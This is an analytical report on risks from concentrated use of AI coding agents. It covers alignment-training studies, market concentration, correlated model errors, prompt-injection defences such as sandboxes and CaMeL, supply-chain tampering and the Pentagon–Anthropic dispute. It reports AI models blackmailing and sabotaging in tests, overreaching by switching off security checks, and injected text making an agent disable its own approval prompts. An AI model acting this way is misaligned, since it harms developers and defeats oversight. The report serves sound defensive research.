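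To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such examples.

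The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

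They also trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment with smaller models, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

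The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new situations, but that the most obvious training doesn't. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is more recent and isn't limited to a few fictional dilemmas.

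OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports the more cautious view. It tests a related method, in which a model is trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs between pretraining and post-training. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. In realistic conversations and agentic tasks, it made little difference which documents the model was trained on. Anthropic used different documents and models and combined the documents with other training, so OpenAI's result doesn't refute Kutasov's, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details that another company might not reproduce.

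Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its practice tasks reward cheating. Overreach may be closer to that problem than to blackmail, because it also comes from trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which still overreached in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. In October, according to Syzov, Anthropic said its alignment training was not yet enough for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer.

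When safety training generalises poorly, every copy of the model has the same gaps. If the training never taught the model to leave a failing security check switched on, any copy may switch one off when a developer asks it to get the tests passing.

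## 2026: how concentrated use has become, and how correlated failure would be

The harm from a gap like this depends on how many developers rely on the same model family, and nobody publishes that number. The available figures count a product's users, pull requests started by agents, or code signed by agents, and they lead to very different estimates of how concentrated use is.

### Three ways to count

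JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July 2026. Ninety percent used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68 percent daily. The table shows how many used each product at work.

| Product | May to July 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 39% | 18% (January) |
| GitHub Copilot | 21% | 29% (a year before) |
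| Codex | 16% | 3% (January) |
| Cursor | 12% | 18% (January) |
| JetBrains' own agents | 9% | not given |
| OpenCode | 7% | not given |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | about the same |

In about half a year, Claude Code's share doubled and Codex's grew fivefold, so any measure of concentration soon goes out of date. The survey also gives equal weight to a developer who asks an agent one question a week and one who keeps several agents running all day.

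GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports that more than 40 percent of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number at 110 million, about six times as many as in March, and notes that GitHub's totals generally include private repositories. These figures don't show which models wrote the drafts or whether the results were any good.

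Important open-source projects seem to have adopted agents more slowly. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at a million repositories it considers critical. Agents co-authored 10 percent of pull requests in those repositories in May 2026, up from 2 percent in October 2025. Timing may explain part of the difference, since activity on GitHub picked up around June.

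The most lopsided figure comes from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a December index of public GitHub commits and pull requests that carry an agent's mark. Claude Code accounted for 83 percent of the 225.8 million items. Together with Cursor and Replit's agent, it accounted for 94 percent.

This almost certainly overstates Claude Code's lead. Claude Code signs its commits by default, whereas Codex leaves no mark when developers run it from their own command line, and most work in Cursor's editor appears under the developer's name. GitHub sells Copilot mainly to companies whose repositories are private. Amplifying also counts Codex's work in pull requests, each of which contains at least one commit, but most of Claude Code's in single commits. It warns against reading the figure as a like-for-like ranking.

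Amplifying sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found an agent's mark on only 17.8 percent, less than half of GitHub's share for September. Either much of agents' work goes unmarked or private projects use agents more. The survey is therefore best treated as a low estimate of concentration and the index as a high one.

### What concentration changes

Suppose that each model family has the same chance *p* of being compromised over some period, and that a compromise affects all of the family's users. Each family then adds *p* times its share of use to the average share affected. Since the shares add up to 1, that average is *p*, however the market is divided.

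The variance, which measures how far the outcome tends to stray from the average, does depend on how use is divided among families. Each *X* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so a family with share *s* contributes *s*² × *p*(1 − *p*). These contributions add up to *H* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *H*, the concentration index, is the sum of the squared shares. *H* is 1 for a single supplier and near 0 for many small ones.

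Families that tend to fail together add to the variance. If *r* is the correlation between any two families, a pair with shares *s* and *t* adds 2*st* × *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The squared shares and the doubled products of all the pairs make up the square of the total share, which is 1, so the doubled products sum to 1 − *H*. The variance is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) × [*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)]

The bracket depends only on concentration when *r* is 0, but when *r* is 1 it equals 1 whatever *H* is, so seven families are no safer than one. Dividing 1 by the bracket gives the number of equal, independent families that would produce the same variance.

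The table compares the two estimates using illustrative values of 1 percent for *p* and 0 for *r*. The survey shares add up to 110 percent because some developers use several products, so the first column shows each share divided by 1.1. For now, the calculation treats each product as a separate family.

| | Survey shares | Marked public output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 35% | 83% |
| Concentration index *H* | 0.21 | 0.70 |
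| Equivalent number of equal, independent families | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Average share of use affected | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Chance that at least half of use is hit | 0.02% | 1% |

In the survey case, no product has half of the market, so Claude Code and either Copilot or Codex would have to be compromised in the same period. The chance is 0.01 percent for each pair, or about 0.02 percent in total. In the other case, one compromise at the market leader is enough, and the chance of that is 1 percent, about fifty times as high.

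A compromise of half the profession would probably do more than fifty times the damage of one that hit 1 percent, because it would also hit many of the people and tools needed for the repair. Geer's group had the same worry about cascades in 2003. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of users hit, the two markets would be equally bad, because the average loss would be the same.

Dividing the market among seven independent families makes each failure smaller but more likely that at least one will occur. If each family has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 percent. A divided market therefore favors an attacker who needs only one developer with the right to publish a popular package.

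The averages are equal only if every family has the same *p*. If attackers concentrated on the family with 83 percent of use and doubled its risk, the average loss would rise from 1 to 1.83 percent. If that family's developer instead spent some of its larger income on security and halved the risk, the average would fall to about 0.6 percent. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Even a weak correlation between failures sharply reduces the benefit of having several families. An *r* of 0.1 would raise the chance that two given families are both compromised from one in 10,000 to about one in 900. At an *r* of about 0.62, the market with seven products would have the same variance as the market with an 83 percent leader and independent failures.

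### Product shares are not family shares

The survey column's main weakness is that it treats each product as a separate model family. According to JetBrains, 39 percent of Copilot users use Copilot in JetBrains editors, where the chat window can also run Claude Agent, Codex and OpenCode. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) describes Copilot Fusion, launched in October, which picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task. A developer who uses only Copilot may therefore depend on several model families within an hour.

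If about a third of the use of Copilot, Cursor, OpenCode and JetBrains' agents ran on Claude models, Claude would account for half of all use. The chance of a compromise hitting half of all use would then be about 1 percent, as in the high estimate, even though no product's share had changed. The surveys and counts above don't show the true fraction.

A model family's share of use can also overstate the danger, because a fault may be in only one version of a model. The right share depends on where the compromise enters. It is the product's share for a tampered extension, and the combined share of every product that runs the model for bad weights. Neither share helps much with text hidden in a repository, because the same text may work on several companies' agents.

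### Two agents in one company

Adding a second agent can increase the risk for a company that wants to keep intruders out altogether. With one agent, its exposure in this example is 1 percent. If it gives half its developers a second agent from another family, and both agents have full access to its systems, an attacker can get in through either. The exposure rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Each compromise would reach only half the developers, but that doesn't help much if an attacker needs only one set of stolen keys.

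A second model family helps much more if it has to approve the first one's work. A harmful change then gets through only if both families are compromised, and the chance of that is 0.01 percent if the compromises are independent. Amplifying found a human reviewer on fewer than half of the merged agent pull requests it sampled in larger projects, so a second model would often be the only other reviewer.

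In practice, the protection would be weaker. With an *r* of 0.1, the figure would be 0.11 percent rather than 0.01 percent. The protection also depends on the reviewer seeing everything the first agent does. A model that reads only pull requests would miss a command that had already sent the developer's passwords to a stranger.

An uncompromised reviewer can also miss harmful changes. If it misses one in five, the company's exposure is about 0.2 percent, nearly all of it from missed changes rather than a second compromise. The value of a second model family therefore depends largely on whether it detects the first family's harmful changes.

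### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

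Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so a buyer who picks the two best models may get two that tend to fail in the same way.

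Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. Much the same would happen when one model reviews another's code. A reviewer from a different provider should help somewhat, but it will miss some of the same mistakes.

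Two forecasting studies give numbers that resemble *r* in the formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model and concluded that ten copies are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The bracket in the formula gives the same answer for ten equal shares.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests shared training data, similar training methods and similar architectures as causes. The paper measures error as the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw, so these figures probably exaggerate how alike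 the models are.

Experiments with code are more relevant. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students. The 69 attempts covered five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

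Programs from different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They regard this as strong evidence for the method. However, one very bad program had caused more than half of the failures behind the first average, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members had made the geometry mistake, which voting could not correct.

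*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, which compared twelve models, many of them small or old by now, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 percent for five programs from one model.

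The programs' failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which is bad for security because attackers look for unusual inputs. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim's team found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Nogueira's team measured whether models failed the same test, while Kim's measured whether they chose the same wrong answer, so it is still unclear whether models will become more alike as they improve.

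For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts, then had Claude Code review the nine results for security flaws. Claude Code reported 17 classes of vulnerability, of which 9 appeared in code from all three products and 14 in code from at least two.

The comparison is small, with one run per script, and nobody checked the findings by hand. Kahn and Hastings limited Claude Code to five findings per script, and it reached that limit every time, for a total of 45. The limit partly explains why the totals for the three products are nearly equal. Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the three products may not represent three model families.

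Still, the overlap fits the other evidence. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found vulnerabilities in the output of all seven tools it tested, though the models are now old. The tools did not always fail together. In one example, Gemini's code let a visitor read any file on the server, but the code IBM's watsonx wrote for the same request did not.

All these studies concern unintentional mistakes. They are good evidence that a second model family will miss some of the first's mistakes, but weak evidence about whether two companies would be compromised in the same period. A stolen key at one provider doesn't make a theft at another much more likely, but poisoned web pages that both companies collect, or a training method that both use, could affect both. A single *r* is therefore a simplification, because it is probably near 0 for most thefts and tampering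 and much higher for ordinary insecure habits.

### Why buyers choose alike

Buyers may converge on one AI model even if they would collectively do better with several. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen in a simple model of hiring. They started from the comparison with crops that Geer and others had made popular in computer security. They showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if nothing goes wrong, whereas the usual worry was that it would work well until something unexpected happened.

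In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the applicant the algorithm ranked second. Its own recruiter would have ranked the applicants independently and might have found somebody the algorithm underrated.

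Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, a hiring algorithm can be just enough better than human recruiters that each of two firms does best to use it, whatever the other does. Together, though, the firms would hire better people if neither used it.

The conflict between private and collective interest that Felten had described for operating systems also exists for coding agents. The proof doesn't apply to them directly, though, because two companies can use the same agent without taking anything from each other.

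Even in hiring, the loss from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out how large the loss can get and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. That result covers the average quality of decisions but leaves out sudden shocks, which are the main concern with compromised software.

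Buying from different suppliers may not restore much variety. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the agreement was correct, but the models' errors were also correlated.

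### One supplier, one repair

Concentration also has advantages. The strongest is that if most developers use one family, a single fix protects most of them. When seven families share a weakness, seven companies have to write and test a fix, and customers of the slowest remain exposed. Plugin4Shell was an example in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents and Microsoft had not.

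Central repair is especially quick for a hosted model, because the provider can replace it on its own servers without asking customers to install anything. The provider can also switch the model off, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in Copilot, but switching it off is much easier when customers have another model to use. A provider with 83 percent of the market might hesitate because it would be stopping most of the profession's agents at once, so the argument for concentration is weaker when one provider is that dominant.

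Wide use can also expose a fault sooner. Suppose that one in a thousand people who encounter a fault recognises and reports it. The first report will take a thousand encounters on average, whether the model family has ten thousand users or ten million, but the more popular family will reach that number much faster. Discovering seven different faults in seven families would take about seven thousand encounters, so sharing a single model with one fault would spare many people.

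After the first report, though, the number of victims grows faster for the popular model family until its provider acts, so early discovery helps only if the provider responds quickly.

The argument fails for backdoors with rare triggers, because even ten million users would see nothing to report before the trigger occurs. If the trigger is a date, the backdoor affects everyone on the first day that anyone could notice it. Wide use is therefore a good way to expose careless habits and clumsy overreach, which appear in ordinary work, but a poor way to expose a deliberate attack.

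### PHP's emergency fixes

A crisis in October 2026 tested both arguments on a product far more dominant than any coding agent. PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, underpins about 70 percent of websites, according to Adam Engst, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Two flaws in PHP allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. PHP's maintainers had planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked beforehand, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

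Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, and the maintainers released four corrected versions on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

Central repair worked well up to the point of release, with one project producing the fix for most of the web. But each operator runs a separate copy of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent that day finding out whether they had PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it was installed. Many servers were also running outdated versions. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how companies such as Cisco and Red Hat had to check their own products.

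The extent of the damage is unclear. The security company WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws on the day of the release, but according to Alspach it did not establish how many organisations the attackers had compromised. Operators who took their sites offline until they could install the fix may have limited the harm.

The flaws were not found early. Tsai quotes unconfirmed reports that they go back to PHP 5, which came out in 2004. If so, two decades of use on much of the web had not exposed them, presumably because ordinary visitors don't send requests that trigger them. A hidden backdoor in a popular coding model could go unnoticed in the same way.

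A provider that hosts its own model could avoid most of the confusion that PHP's operators went through, since it would only have to update its own servers. But the update would not correct any flawed code the model had already written. Each customer would still have to find that code, fix it and get the new version to its users.

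## 2025 and 2026: what providers, companies and governments have done

No provider has found a reliable way to stop a model from treating a stranger's text as an instruction. Most defences against hidden instructions therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey one, and try to limit the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended designing systems this way in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), because developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as websites can prevent SQL injection.

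### Approvals, sandboxes and keys

The simplest defence is for the harness to ask the developer before each edit or command. She can then stop any harmful action she recognises, whatever caused it. But this takes up her attention, and she will stop reading the requests if there are too many. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but someone who has just approved many in a row may not look closely at the next one.

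Developers can reduce the interruptions by allowlisting commands that the agent may run without asking. Liu and colleagues report that in versions of Cursor before 2.3, some basic commands ran without approval even when the list was empty. Copilot had a worse problem, since injected text could make the agent change its own settings so that it no longer had to ask. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025. Filters for malicious text are no substitute, because they stop working well once attackers adapt to them, as Maloyan and Namiot found in their review.

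A sandbox enforces its limits whether or not anyone is paying attention. It also saves the developer time, because the agent can work inside it with fewer requests for approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced these requests by 84 percent in its internal use. A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent that can read only the project's files could still send the company's source code to a stranger if it can contact any website, and an agent with no network access could plant a command that runs later, outside the sandbox, if it can edit any file.

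The main drawback of blocking an agent's internet access is that programming often requires it, if only to download dependencies. A company can limit the agent to a few approved sites, but an approved site may also accept uploads. The attackers in the first Nx case posted stolen keys on GitHub, which few software companies could block.

Giving the agent its own, more limited keys would leave less for an attacker to steal. To fix the invoice bug, the agent could use a key that only permits changes to one repository and expires that evening. Someone has to set this up for each project, which is probably why agents so often run with the developer's own keys.

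None of these limits stops an agent from writing harmful code into the project, as agents did in the AIShellJack tests. A sandbox may therefore only delay the attack until the developer runs that code outside it.

### CaMeL: deciding before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to keep untrusted text from determining an agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works and presents a successor.

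Suppose the developer asks an agent to find the customer's email address in the bug report and send the corrected invoice to it. The planning model receives her request but not the report. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the report, extracts an address and sends the invoice to it. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the report to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the address that the model returns. If the report also contains an instruction to upload the developer's keys, they are not uploaded, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one.

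The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that checks the tags. If the invoice's tag allows it to be sent only to the customer's address in the company's records, the policy blocks the call that would send it to the attacker.

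An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. But AgentDojo consists of office work such as handling email and making payments, and CaMeL is less suited to programming. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the two-model design has no solution for tasks in which the untrusted material determines the steps. An agent that follows a project's installation guide has to take its steps from the guide, and an agent that fixes a bug often can't know what to do next until it has read an error message. Letting the quarantined model choose the steps would remove the guarantee.

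*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a smaller gap in the tagging. When a step is skipped because of a secret value, CaMeL doesn't mark the result as depending on that value. An observer could learn one yes-or-no fact about the secret this way. One leak would matter little, but an attacker who could repeat it might learn more.

Researchers have since extended CaMeL, which checks its policies when a tool is about to run, sometimes halfway through a task. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, so that software can check a plan before the plan starts. It can also express requirements that something must eventually happen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) deals with teams of agents, where a stranger's text may pass from one agent to the next and arrive looking like a legitimate request. These designs may suit narrow jobs, such as sorting bug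 reports, sooner than they suit open-ended programming.

### Signatures, scans and waiting periods

A sandbox is usually part of the harness, so it gives little protection if an attacker has altered the harness. Defence against that has to come earlier, when publishers release tools and marketplaces distribute them.

In October 2025, Wiz reported that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens in public repositories. Some of the tokens worked on Open VSX, the registry whose extensions Cursor copies. Attackers had used leaked tokens to publish extensions that stole developers' credentials. Researchers counted 35,800 downloads, but the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) argues that bots inflated the count.

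The foundation, which runs Open VSX, revoked the tokens and removed the extensions. It also gave its tokens a recognisable prefix so that automated searches can find leaked ones. It announced that tokens would expire sooner and be easier to revoke, and that Open VSX would scan each extension for malicious code and embedded secrets before users could download it.

Shorter token lifetimes make tokens left in old repositories useless, with little inconvenience to honest publishers. They do less against an attacker who uses a stolen token quickly. TeamPCP took only about a week to get from the TanStack packages to Nx Console. Scanning catches careless attackers, but the malicious version of Nx Console downloaded its harmful code after it started, which left less for a scanner to find. Neither measure would have prevented the tampering at Cursor in October 2026, because that attacker altered Cursor's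 stored copies of extensions after Open VSX had published the originals.

A digital signature could have exposed those copies. The publisher signs each release with a secret key, and the editor checks that the file still matches the signature. If Cursor's editor had checked the extension for a valid Anthropic signature, it could have rejected the altered version. Signing doesn't help when the attacker controls the release process. SolarWinds, for example, signed its own compromised updates.

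Liu and colleagues note that shared skills have no code signing or security review. For tools connected through MCP, Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposal to sign each tool and fix its version, so that the tool's owner can't change it after a user approves it. Plugin4Shell showed that this works only if the agent checks what it receives.

A short wait before installing updates would have been enough to avoid the malicious version of Nx Console, but waiting only helps if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Someone has to try it first, such as a small share of users, as in CrowdStrike's staged releases, or a security company that tests new versions on isolated machines. Few people would want to wait for an urgent fix like PHP's in October, but if publishers can mark a release as urgent to skip the wait, so can someone who has stolen a publisher's account.

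### Who checks the code

If the model itself is faulty, someone or something else has to check its work. Wheeler's test for corrupted compilers needed a second, unrelated compiler for this reason. The usual independent check on code is a human reviewer.

That check is often missing. Amplifying examined 268 agent-written pull requests that projects had merged between July 30 and August 28, 2026, and found that a person other than the author had reviewed 44 percent of them. The sample included only repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, so it left out most throwaway projects. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 38 to 50 percent. The figure may also understate how much of this code people check, because it doesn't count developers who carefully reviewed their own agent's work before merging it.

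Review rates varied widely by product. People reviewed nearly all the changes made by Cursor and Copilot's agent, while most changes by Codex and by Devin, another coding agent, were merged without a second reader. Devin's changes took a median of 1.8 hours to merge with a reviewer and 20 minutes without one. Amplifying also found that 69 percent of Codex's merged changes touched a test file, compared with 48 percent for Claude Code. Some teams may be relying on tests instead of reviewers. That would be reasonable if people had written the tests, but a faulty model that writes both the code and its tests may write tests that miss its own faults.

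Reviewers also have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra work wasn't obviously worse, but the same share of twice as many changes still means that twice as many bad changes get in before someone reverses them. The measure also misses flaws that nobody notices, such as a well-made backdoor.

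A model from a different family can also review the changes, and a scanner can check the coding model for poisoning, but both will miss some flaws. Automatic checks with fixed rules have the advantage that a model cannot get bad code past them by persuasion.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A machine-checked proof is the strictest check of this kind. Someone first states a property in a formal language, for example that a program never reads memory outside the area reserved for it. The proof consists of steps so small that a fairly simple program, the proof checker, can verify each one. The checker would reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, even if it came from a faulty model.

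Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs that violated the property to be proved.

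These proofs cover only particular security properties. For one library for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once.

It also doesn't show that the library does what its users expect. Thompson's corrupted login program accepted a second password, and it could have done so without any memory errors. To rule out that kind of backdoor, someone would have to state exactly who may log in and prove that nobody else can. If the same model writes that statement, it could leave a gap, by mistake or otherwise, and the proof would still be valid. People still have to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the program and its proof.

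Such proofs are most useful for widely shared components, where one person's work protects every user. Heartbleed was a memory error in this kind of library. Proofs are less practical for the accounting program with the invoice bug, because its requirements change every month and may never have been written down.

### Official standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the initiative aims to produce technical standards and guidance on security, how agents prove their identity and how they work with other systems. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that they could comment or take part in listening sessions in March and April.

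A service often can't distinguish a developer from a coding agent using her key. If agents had their own identities, a company could give them fewer permissions and trace each action to the agent that took it. With a common standard, companies wouldn't each have to invent their own way to identify agents. But the standard would need wide adoption to make much difference, and a correctly identified agent can still follow a stranger's instructions.

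### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's most forceful action against an AI supplier came from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. From late 2025, the department demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

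On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In a memorandum supporting the formal designation a few days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

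Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The court held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising the government, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law at issue in that case.

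The ruling gives unusual detail about what a provider can do to a model after delivering it. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on the department's systems, or see the department's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

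The court noted that the government had not explained why testing would fail to catch hidden biases. This counted against the government, which had to justify its decision. One possible technical explanation is that ordinary tests may not contain the trigger for a backdoor, which is why Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well on them as clean ones. But tests could miss a backdoor in any supplier's model for the same reason, and the government had no evidence of one in Claude.

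On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it refuses to work. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the ruling.

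Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulation" to mean deliberate, deceptive interference, because the law lists it alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of its narrower law. The two courts also largely agree about the technology. Anthropic can't access or alter a copy that the department is running, but it decides what the next version will be like.

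The majority's reasoning about influence applies to every company that trains a model. Replacing Anthropic might end the disagreement over terms, but the new supplier would have the same power over future versions of its own models. Most companies are also more exposed than the department was, because they use models on the provider's servers and have no fixed copy to test.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter access can be a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. When GitHub suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, for example, customers lost the model although no one meant them harm. Whether the risk justifies excluding a supplier is a separate question. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that a lawyer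 for Anthropic said at the May hearing that the government could simply decline to buy the product. The majority answered in its ruling that Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break, given the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

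### Second suppliers and open models

The dispute also showed how disruptive a sudden change of supplier can be. The California court suspended the government's measures on March 26, after four weeks. By then, contractors had begun to assess how much they depended on Claude, and many were looking for ways to stop using it. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had built Claude's work into their own products and didn't know what the rules required. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model so it could continue working under a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

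A company can prepare by testing a second supplier's agent on its own projects, which takes staff time and perhaps a second subscription. The company can keep that agent switched off until it is needed, so that attackers don't gain another way in.

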